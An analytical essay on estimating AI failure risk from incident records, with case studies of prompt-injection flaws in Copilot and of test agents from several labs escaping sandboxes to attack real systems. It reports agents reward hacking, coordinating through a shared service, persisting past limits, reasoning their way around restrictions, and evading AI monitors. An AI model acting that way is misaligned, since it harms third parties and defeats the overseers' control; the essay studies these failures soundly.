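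A surprising failure is informative because it would be unlikely in a sound product. Suppose a vendor has built an assistant so that it cannot contact outside servers, and it sends a file to one anyway. A sound product should almost never do that, so the failure's probability in an unsound product is large relative to its probability in a sound one. A chatbot that reveals its own standing instructions is much less surprising, so it is much weaker evidence.

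The cause of a failure also determines which hypotheses it is evidence about. EchoLeak made it more probable that rival assistants had similar vulnerabilities, because they share the weakness that caused it. If Meta's account is right, its missing address check was about as probable whether or not other companies' chatbots are safe, so the likelihood ratio for a hypothesis about those chatbots is close to 1. A patch makes a past failure much less relevant to next year's risk only if it removes the cause.

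Heavy use makes a single failure less informative. Suppose a sound product causes one public failure per million sessions and a flawed one causes three. Over 100,000 sessions, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% for the sound product and 26% for the flawed one, a ratio of 2.7. Over five million sessions, both are almost certain to fail at least once, and the ratio drops to just over 1. But the number of failures is still very informative, since the sound product should have about five and the flawed one about fifteen. If failures are independent, a count of fifteen is roughly 650 times as probable for the flawed product. So for a widely used product, the useful evidence is the failure rate per session, which outsiders can seldom work out.

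Underreporting doesn't weaken the evidence if it affects both products equally. If only half of all failures become public, whichever product they occur in, both probabilities fall by about half and the ratio stays at 3. The ratio changes when failures in one kind of product are more likely to be reported. Suppose reporters cover every failure at a famous company with a sound product, but only a third of the failures at an obscure company with a flawed one. The probability of a public failure is then 0.2 for both products, and a news story no longer helps a reader tell them apart. Measurement is needed to establish how strong such biases are among real AI incidents.

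### Why repeated reports can add little

A second failure with a ratio of 3 would take the company's belief from 25% to 50%, and a third would take it to 75%. But each ratio has to account for how probable that failure was given the ones before it. The Instagram hackers got into more than 20,000 accounts. Once thieves knew about the hole, thousands of further takeovers were to be expected whether or not Meta's assistant had a deeper design flaw. The later takeovers show how long Meta took to notice, but they add almost nothing to the evidence for such a flaw.

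Investors make the same mistake when they treat daily market falls as independent. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, notes that the Nasdaq index fell by 10% in a day about once every four years, or roughly one trading day in a thousand. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would have a one-in-a-billion chance and happen about once in four million years. Crashes of that size have happened many times within a few decades, because one large fall makes another more likely. A run of failures with one cause can likewise look like overwhelming proof if each failure is counted as independent evidence.

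A failure that recurs after a patch is good evidence that the patch did not remove the cause. The three ReLeak attacks on Copilot are evidence of this kind, but they are weaker evidence than three discoveries by separate teams would be, because one team found them all.

Willison's list of seventeen products open to data theft is persuasive evidence of a shared weakness because the vendors are so varied. An eighteenth product would not surprise someone who already accepts that the weakness is shared, so it would do little to change their belief.

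### Estimating the failures that nobody has seen

An incident record can also help estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. Suppose someone sorts 50 failures into types by cause, and 12 of the failures are the only examples of their type. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures, which is 12/50, or 24%.

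This works because 12 of the 50 failures are the only ones of their type, so each would have looked new to someone who had seen only the other 49. If the next failure is like a random member of the collection, it has about the same chance, 12 in 50, of looking new. Alan Turing developed the method while breaking the German Enigma codes during the Second World War, according to his colleague I. J. Good. Ecologists now use it to estimate how many animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet found.

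*STADS* (Böhme 2018) applied this method to software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds generated inputs to another program to try to make it crash. If it runs for a week and finds nothing, the tester still doesn't know how much risk remains. Böhme treated each route that an input takes through the code as a species. In one test of a widely used image library, 447 routes had appeared exactly once after 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, so the chance that the next input would take a new route was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer had not found a crash, so any input that caused one would count as a new species. The estimate was therefore an upper limit on the chance that the next input would expose a fault.

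This gives a security assessor a more informative result to report than "we found nothing". *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets the number as the chance that an attacker with no more resources and no better fuzzer than the assessor would find a vulnerability the assessor missed. An assessor who spends a weekend on a product therefore learns little about what a determined criminal group could find.

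The estimate needs a large sample, stable probabilities, and a way of collecting cases that can reach every type, and public AI failures may not meet these conditions. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/n, where n is the sample size. For 50 failures, that means a typical error of up to about 14 percentage points, which is large next to an estimate of 24%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which adapts the method to explain why chatbots state falsehoods, quotes a general bound on the error. At 95% confidence and 50 cases, the bound is about 74 points in either direction, so it guarantees almost nothing. Reducing it to 5 points would take more than 10,000 cases.

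The probabilities are also unlikely to stay stable, because vendors keep adding features and attackers abandon tricks that stop working. Software testing has a similar problem with search tools that learn from what they find. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk for these tools, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. Human attackers also learn, so their next successful attack may be more novel than past incidents suggest.

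Linked discoveries push the estimate the other way. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth run of a test enters an unexplored part of a program and reveals over a thousand new pieces of code. The usual calculation divides the number of pieces seen only once by the number of runs and gets 10.21, an impossible value for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once, and get 3 out of 100. On real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the usual method's. Someone who tallies AI failures could similarly count a report that reveals several related holes as one discovery.

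Böhme points out that a net cannot catch species smaller than its mesh. Similarly, failures that companies notice and keep quiet about never enter a public collection, and the Good–Turing estimate can't account for them.

The result also depends on how finely someone divides failures into types. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) used the method to estimate how many of the situations that a machine-learning system will meet are rare or absent in its data. They split wearable-sensor recordings of 14 activities into 78 situations according to the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement. Under a still finer division, about 95% of expected use fell into situations with fewer than five examples. The estimated chance of a new type of AI failure can similarly range from zero, if someone files all 50 failures under "prompt injection", to 100%, if every failure gets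 its own type. Sorting failures by the change that would have prevented them is probably most useful, because it ties the estimate to something a vendor could do.

Unlike Böhme's sample, which includes the millions of inputs that caused no trouble, a list of 50 AI failures leaves out every session that went well. So the 24%, even if accurate, is only the chance that the next failure, if there is one, will be new. It doesn't indicate how soon that failure will come or how much damage it will do.

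### What silence shows

If a product has had no known failures, the highest failure rate that its record can't exclude, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, a product that fails once in 1,000 sessions on average still has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent sessions without failing (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 3,000 clean sessions exclude only rates above 1 in 1,000. At a million sessions a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a thousand failures every day. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave the rule for samples of more than 30 patients and urged surgeons to remember it when they read that an operation has had no complications.

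The rule works only if somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that whenever a study reports "zero events", readers ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. Data theft is easy to miss because the owner still has the data. If a company's monitoring would catch only half of all leaks, 3,000 sessions without an alert exclude only leak rates above 1 in 500. The sessions also have to resemble the dangerous situation, because 3,000 employee requests to summarize honest emails provide no evidence of how the assistant treats a malicious one.

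*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when a side effect turns up only after a medicine is on sale, drug regulators' guidance advises against estimating its frequency from the reports that doctors and patients choose to send in. Companies instead apply the rule of three to the trials, in which nobody had the side effect but the number of patients is known. This can make a rare side effect look more common than it is. Regulators accept that distortion rather than rely on reports with no dependable count of users, and public reports of AI failures also lack such a count.

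Treating an upper limit as a best guess can lead to bad choices. Suppose a new assistant has had no failures in 300 sessions and an old one has had ten in 3,000. The upper limit on the new assistant's failure rate is 1 in 100, while the old one's observed rate is about 1 in 300. A buyer who compares those two numbers will prefer the old assistant, even though it is the only one known to fail. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can backfire in this way when people use them in later calculations, and recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative" by starting from everything one already knows.

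Someone with no prior information still has to choose a starting assumption, and the estimate depends on that choice. After 3,000 clean sessions, one standard formula for this situation gives a failure rate of about 1 in 3,000, and another gives about 1 in 6,000. A buyer of a mail assistant does have prior information, because researchers have broken into many similar products. An estimate based on those cases should hardly change after 3,000 clean sessions with no attacker present.

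A lack of incidents is even weaker evidence of safety when conditions are about to change. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers whether governments that had agreed to restrict AI development could relax the limits because no incidents had occurred. He regards this as weak evidence in favour, but thinks it far from clear that safety under the restrictions would continue without them. He adds that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. A company that is about to let a read-only assistant make payments has a similar problem, since the assistant's record without incidents comes from a period when it could do less harm.

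### Catastrophes that leave no one to record them

For the most extreme harms, there may be a deeper problem with relying on the past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, point out that no observer can find their own extinction in the historical record. They were writing mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and illustrate the effect with a simple model. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe occurred in some past period, and Q the probability that humans would survive it. The probability that it occurred, given that humans are still here, is

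PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to about 0.09. Survivors who estimated the risk directly from their own history would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that nobody should have any confidence in historical estimates of the risk of events that would certainly have killed everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survivors do not need to correct for this because it does not bias estimates from the historical record. *Against Anthropic Shadow* defends a similar position by imagining a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. Observers who already know their planet's history learn nothing more about the risk from the sky's colour, and the paper argues that they likewise learn nothing more from having survived. The two sides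 disagree about what to infer from the record, but neither thinks survivors could find in it a catastrophe that had killed everybody.

No one would be left to report human extinction, but this selection effect hardly applies to security failures such as a leaked mailbox, which people survive and can report. It does weaken the argument that AI is unlikely to destroy humanity because it has never done so. That argument would be weak even without the selection effect, since capable AI agents have existed for only a few years and later ones will be different. Some estimates of cosmic risk avoid the effect. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* proposes an upper limit on how often events like the destruction of the Earth by a black hole occur, but it treats those events as unrelated to human technology, so the limit can't be used for AI. Ćirković and colleagues suggest avoiding the effect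 for some hazards by studying the cause directly. Astronomers can count asteroids instead of craters, and the equivalent for AI would be to examine what the systems can do and how they fail.

### From small losses to extreme ones

Even where the record is good, small events reveal less about extreme ones than they might seem to. Many kinds of loss have a heavy tail, meaning that a few enormous events make up much of the total. A common model is the power law, in which the chance of an event of size x or larger is proportional to 1/x^μ. The exponent μ determines how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimate μ at about 0.7 for the number of identities lost in a breach, while Sornette gives about 1.5 for the revenues of Hollywood films.

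| Event at least this many times larger | How much rarer with exponent 0.7 | How much rarer with exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 times | 32 times |
| 100 | 25 times | 1,000 times |
| 1,000 | 126 times | 31,600 times |

Suppose a company knows of 500 leaks that each exposed at least 1,000 people. If the exponent is 0.7, about four of them should have exposed a million or more. If it is 1.5, none should have, and the company would need to collect over 30,000 leaks before one of that size became likely. A single leak gives almost no information about which exponent applies. Maillart and Sornette's margin of error, 0.1 in either direction, puts the 126 in the table anywhere from 63 to 251.

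An exponent below 1 also makes past averages misleading. The longer the record, the more likely it is to include an event that dwarfs all the earlier ones, so total losses grow faster than time does. With an exponent of 0.7, doubling the period multiplies the typical total by about 2.7. A deployer whose assistant has leaked only trivial amounts in two years may not have run it long enough to see a large leak.

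These calculations assume that large events are small ones that happened to keep growing. If so, one can estimate how often large leaks will occur from how often small ones do. Sornette argues that in some systems the largest events, which he calls "dragon-kings", have a different cause. When a material is under strain, for example, tiny cracks release bursts of energy whose sizes follow a power law. But when the material finally breaks, it releases many times more energy than the largest earlier burst, because the cracks accelerate one another's growth. Extrapolating from the earlier bursts would badly underestimate the final break.

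*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) finds a similar pattern in radiation releases from nuclear accidents. Releases above a certain severity seem to form a separate group. The paper's model gives each of the four largest at least a 94% probability of belonging to that group, and the fifth almost none. Four events are a small sample for defining a category, but if the pattern is real, a long record of minor accidents would be a poor guide to the frequency of the worst ones.

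Sornette is still somewhat hopeful about prediction, because he thinks a separate mechanism can produce its own early signs. Engineers try to predict when a material will break by looking for changes in the pattern of cracking rather than relying on the size of the latest crack. For AI, the equivalent would be a change in how systems fail, such as from obeying instructions in a stranger's email to hiding actions from their operators.

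## What investigated failures show about their causes

Noticing a change in how AI systems fail requires knowing why they have failed so far. For each investigated failure, it helps to ask what the system exposed or did, whether the cause was ordinary software or something specific to AI, whether the fix removed the cause or only blocked one way of exploiting it, and whether the same kind of failure came back. Some of the best-known cases are flaws that researchers demonstrated before any attacker is known to have used them, while others involved actual data loss.

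### Failures in ordinary software

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* reports that other users may also have been able to see payment details for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These details included names, email and billing addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of cards, but not full card numbers.

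ChatGPT's servers kept user data in a temporary store and fetched it over a pool of shared connections. Each connection returned answers in the order it received requests. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and an unrelated request could pick it up. The leftover data was usually of the wrong type and caused an error, but occasionally it was of the type the second request expected, and ChatGPT displayed it. The bug was in an open-source library, but it led to a leak when OpenAI changed its servers in a way that caused far more cancellations.

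The language model played no part in this failure. An online shop built on the same library could have shown customers one another's addresses. OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch, although the repair took many attempts, according to the programming blog selfboot.cn (2023). OpenAI also began checking that the stored data it retrieved belonged to the user who had requested it. That check was probably more valuable than the patch, because it should catch misdirected data whatever the cause.

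If Meta's account is right, the Instagram takeovers of 2026 had the same kind of cause as this case. The software failed to confirm that something private was going to the person entitled to it, which websites had to do long before chatbots existed. Two such failures, at different companies and three years apart, are poor evidence of a weakness in AI. They do show that an AI product contains a lot of conventional software, which a buyer has to worry about as well as the model.

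### Copilot after EchoLeak

Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished fixing it in May, a month before the public heard about it. They call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a product in use. That wording is strong, since only researchers are known to have used the flaw to steal data.

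On the day EchoLeak became public, Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already familiar from other products. The weakness Copilot shared with those products was only part of the cause, because three of Microsoft's defenses also failed. These were a detector for planted instructions, a filter for links in Copilot's answers, and limits on which outside servers those answers could contact. The last two are conventional web security, and a better link filter would have stopped the theft even though the model obeyed the email, so the flaw was repairable in a limited sense. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping certain links and images from incoming messages, and that it reportedly let customers keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. The second measure comes closer to removing the cause, since text that Copilot never reads cannot steer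 it. But it also makes Copilot less useful, because people want help with email from outside their company.

In 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed three more flaws with similar results, naming them Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that SearchLeak combined three bugs in Copilot's search feature for businesses and could have given an attacker a user's emails, calendar entries and files. Varonis' *CoSnitch* says that all three flaws require a victim only to click once on a link that looks legitimate. The ReLeak attacks of December 2026 shared EchoLeak's most worrying feature, an email that could expose data without any click.

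SearchLeak and CoSnitch were separate flaws. SearchLeak affected the business version of Copilot, while CoSnitch affected only the consumer version, according to the United Nations University. The pattern that Varonis describes is also a pattern in what the victim does, so it doesn't necessarily reflect a shared fault in the product. Varonis sells security products and has a reason to present its discoveries as a series. But Aim and Varonis are separate companies, so the repeated discoveries can't all be the work of one team returning to a familiar target. They support the view that Microsoft has been blocking individual attack routes while the underlying weakness remains.

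False entries planted in Copilot's memory may also remain after a patch. UNU warns that they can steer later replies, and that the only reliable way to clear them is for users to review and reset the memory themselves, which most never do. Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. For those eight months, customers judging Copilot by its public record were unaware of a serious flaw that Microsoft already knew about. As with EchoLeak, neither company found evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

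### The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody directed the attack, unlike the hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

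Hugging Face did not know at first who had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous system running on an unknown model, and compares it with the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been predicting. It reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal data and that there was no sign of tampering with public models. Four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found evidence that the intrusion came from its own test.

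OpenAI's explanation also changed. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving their test and had gone to extreme lengths to find the answers. The announcement did not mention agents communicating with one another. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described such communication as central to the incident. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving each other messages in a shared internal service, exchanging discoveries and dividing up the work.

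The August account names three other causes in the models' behaviour. The agents tried to cheat by finding answers online, which is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. They also took on goals from one another's messages, and they hardly ever gave up. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they continued because they had read in public material about the test that a correct answer might not be enough. OpenAI's version required only a correct answer, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

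Conventional failures contributed too. The shared service had previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. People also missed chances to intervene. One internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the service failed on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used and removed the exposed credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet. This is unusually clear evidence that the fix closed one route but left the cause in place.

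In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The report's own chronology only partly supports that description. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on web links it couldn't open, and it tried to break through the same internal service to reach them. The task had nothing to do with hacking, and the message board did not yet exist. The attempt failed, so the rare combination may explain why the later intrusion went so far, but an agent had already tried to get past a restriction without it.

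OpenAI has better evidence for a narrower claim, that its products are much less likely to behave this way. When it repeated the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. OpenAI also ran its products' automatic reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI did both checks after the incident, when it already knew to look for this kind of failure.

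### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. A fourth case, from January, became known in August.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
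- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In July, Anthropic therefore judged the first three incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. Claude had written in its reasoning that the systems it was attacking were simulated, and Anthropic took this largely at face value.

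On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement after its researchers reran the model from particular points in the record of the Mythos 5 incident, changing the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same observations one at a time and without the history of the task, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that it was reckless about harm while pursuing a narrow task.

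The other models failed differently from Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 correctly described its target as a real company, but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A clearer instruction about which systems were off limits might well have prevented that incident, but it probably would not have stopped Mythos 5. One configuration mistake therefore exposed at least two different weaknesses in the models.

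Anthropic did not find a definitive root cause of the biased reasoning. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The lower rate is an improvement, but it also means that closing the internet connection removed the opportunity for harm while leaving some of the behaviour in place. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have added protection that the tests lacked.

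Meta's disclosure came a week after Anthropic's first report. Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* reports that a Meta model exploited a flaw in another company's service after Irregular, an outside testing firm, accidentally gave the model internet access. Irregular, which was also Anthropic's testing partner, called this the "exact same" problem with the test environment. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. Meta's early statement describes how the model got out but does not explain why it attacked a real service.

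### Which failures share a cause

| Incident | What the system exposed or did | Cause | What the fix did | Did the same kind of failure return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | Showed users other people's chat titles and perhaps payment details | Ordinary software | Removed the bug and added a check on ownership | None known |
| Instagram, 2026 | Let thieves take over accounts; Meta notified at least 20,225 people | Ordinary software, by Meta's account | Removed the faulty code; Meta disabled the assistant | None known |
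| EchoLeak, 2025 | Could have leaked internal files; no known victims | Prompt injection, plus gaps in web security | Closed the route and let customers restrict outside messages | Yes, most closely in ReLeak |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | Could have leaked emails, calendar entries and files | Three linked bugs in an AI search feature | Closed the reported route | Yes, in other Copilot flaws |
| CoSnitch, 2026 | Could have leaked personal data; no known victims | At least partly specific to AI | Closed the reported route | Yes, in ReLeak |
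| OpenAI models and Hugging Face, 2026 | Broke into servers; took credentials and private code | Model behaviour, software flaws and missed alerts | The first fix closed one route; broader changes followed | Yes, within about a day of the first fix |
| Anthropic's four test incidents, 2026 | Broke into several organisations' systems | Configuration mistake and model behaviour | Added monitoring and stricter rules for test partners | In simulation, less often in newer models |
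| Meta's test incident, 2026 | Exploited a flaw in another company's service | Configuration mistake; model behaviour not yet explained | Irregular says no issues remain open | Too early to say |

Engineers could identify and remove the faulty code behind the ordinary software failures. When the cause lay partly in a model's behaviour, they mostly blocked the route that had led to harm, and similar failures followed. This is consistent with AI-specific weaknesses lasting longer, but looking at eight well-known cases exaggerates the difference. Researchers keep probing Copilot because they keep finding weaknesses there, while hardly anyone outside OpenAI could check for bugs similar to the 2023 one. Ordinary weaknesses can also persist for decades, as SQL injection did.

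Prompt injection is still the strongest candidate for a common cause, and the Copilot cases strengthen it because more than one team found them. The test incidents suggest a second candidate, a tendency of capable agents to keep pursuing a task past the limits that people meant to set. OpenAI calls it persistence and Anthropic calls it recklessness. This candidate is stronger because the two companies found similar behaviour in models they had trained separately. Their evidence about its origin is less consistent. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during training, and that training then reinforced them. Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not become more common during training. Both findings can be right because the companies measured different behaviours, but it is unclear whether one remedy would work for both.

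Meta's and Anthropic's five cases also don't count as independent failures of containment, because they came through the same testing partner and apparently the same mistake. They mostly show that several AI companies relied on one supplier's set-up. They are more independent as evidence about behaviour, because different companies' models attacked real systems once they could reach them. But Anthropic's models had been told to attack something as part of the exercises, which makes their case rather different from that of an office assistant that nobody has asked to break into anything.

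The ChatGPT leak appears to have been isolated, and the Instagram takeovers probably were too, though that judgment relies on Meta's early explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their explanations within six weeks, each giving the model's behaviour a larger role. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they are a reason to treat a company's first diagnosis as provisional when it places the fault outside the model.

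### What case reports leave out

Case reports usually cover only systems that failed, not similar ones that didn't, so they can't show how much any one feature raised the chance of failure. For example, investigators can explain how a planted email led Copilot to expose a file, but not how often Copilot reads such emails harmlessly.

Even when a company publishes a total, it may not give a deployer the failure rate it needs, which is the rate for situations like its own. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That is far below the 80% that Mythos 5 scored in the simulated copy, but neither figure provides the rate a deployer needs. The first covers every run in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, including runs in which Claude had no reason to. The second comes from a situation that researchers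 built to reproduce the failure.

Failures can also be studied only if somebody notices them. Anthropic reached two of the first three victims, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic itself found those incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and its first search missed the fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for review. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is useful evidence, but the reviewer was itself a Claude model. A separate check by Anthropic found that some of its AI monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

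Companies can have conflicting interests in how they diagnose failures. OpenAI has a reason to tell customers that a failure was an outlier. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that investors hear stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). Hugging Face advised defenders to have a model ready to run on their own machines. It had a good practical reason, since commercial models had refused to analyse the attack, but the advice also suits its business, which depends on openly available models.

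A company would be inclined to publish a flattering explanation of its own failure whether or not the explanation was true, so it should persuade readers less, even though it may be correct. Anthropic's September report therefore deserves more weight than its July one, because it withdrew an explanation that had put most of the blame on the test set-up.

Outside investigators provide a useful but limited check on a company's own account of a failure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) comes from two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They state that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is much better than relying on the company alone,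 but six days is a short time to check an investigation that covered millions of test records.

An accurate account of a failure can still mislead if it describes only one run. In July, Anthropic noted that its newest model had stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, and gave this as one reason for cautious optimism. When researchers later reran the model from points in the same incident, it usually continued the attack.

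## What incident counts measure

Case reports describe failures one at a time, so finding out whether AI failures are becoming more common requires the databases that collect them. The most widely quoted annual count more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. This increase is weak evidence that AI systems are becoming more dangerous, because the count also rises when people use AI more and when more failures reach the news.

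### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers to submit failures they have read about, usually in news articles. Human editors then decide whether each submission qualifies and group reports of the same event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. A few busy volunteers can therefore shift the annual total.

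The OECD's automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses a language model to sort clusters of articles from a news service into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it listed 9,218 incidents, compared with 1,460 in the AI Incident Database. Some of the difference is double counting. The monitor groups articles only if they appear within four days of each other, so a follow-up story a month later can become a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

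*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) classifies the AI Incident Database's cases by type of risk and severity of harm. The tracker doesn't gather its own cases, so if it shows the same rise as the database, it adds no independent evidence of that rise. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the tracker's total in March 2026 as 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports. The OECD monitor is only partly independent of the tracker and the database, since it relies on much of the same press coverage.

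A single entry can also represent one victim or thousands. In the AI Incident Database, the same search about self-harm found 12 entries for 2025. Together they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because two of them summarised figures for large groups. Sidhu and colleagues describe how to count a recurring failure, once or many times, as an open problem. The Instagram takeovers, for example, could reasonably be counted as one incident or more than 20,000.

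### What the rise since 2023 shows

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The commonly cited figure for 2023, 149, comes from the previous year's edition. The institute warns that revisions to the database keep changing its totals for past years, so figures from different editions are not strictly comparable.

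Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, present this series as an acceleration of documented harm, and as a sign that safety work is falling behind deployment. The number of extra incidents did grow, from 84 in the first year to 129 in the second, but the growth rate stayed at about 55%. Whether the underlying harm grew at all is a separate question, because three quantities determine the count:

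recorded incidents = harm per use × amount of use × share of harms recorded

Wider use, more complete recording or more dangerous systems could each have produced the rise in the incident count. If use had grown by 20% and the share of incidents recorded by 30%, the count would have risen by 56% even if the systems had become no more dangerous.

The share of harms recorded could easily change that much. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report and find that it fits its definition. Suppose half of the cases that reach each stage get through it, so the database ends up with 1.6% of them. If the pass rate at every stage rose from 50% to 54%, the count would rise by 59% with no change in the number of harms, slightly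 more than it rose in 2025. Nobody knows the real pass rates, but AI has become a much bigger news story, and journalists looking for AI's role in a failure are more likely to find it.

Disclosures also come in clusters. OpenAI's report of the Hugging Face intrusion prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases, so a count by announcement date would show a burst of such failures in the summer of 2026, even though one of Anthropic's cases happened in January.

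Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey ran a survey that doesn't depend on press coverage, asking business leaders about AI incidents in their organisations. The share reporting any was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. These answers depend on what companies notice and will admit to, but they suggest that incidents became more frequent in the same minority of organisations rather than spreading to new ones.

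### A press count tested against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which a press-based count can be checked. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and to declare the miles its cars drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, although those dates span 74. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions in a month to California.

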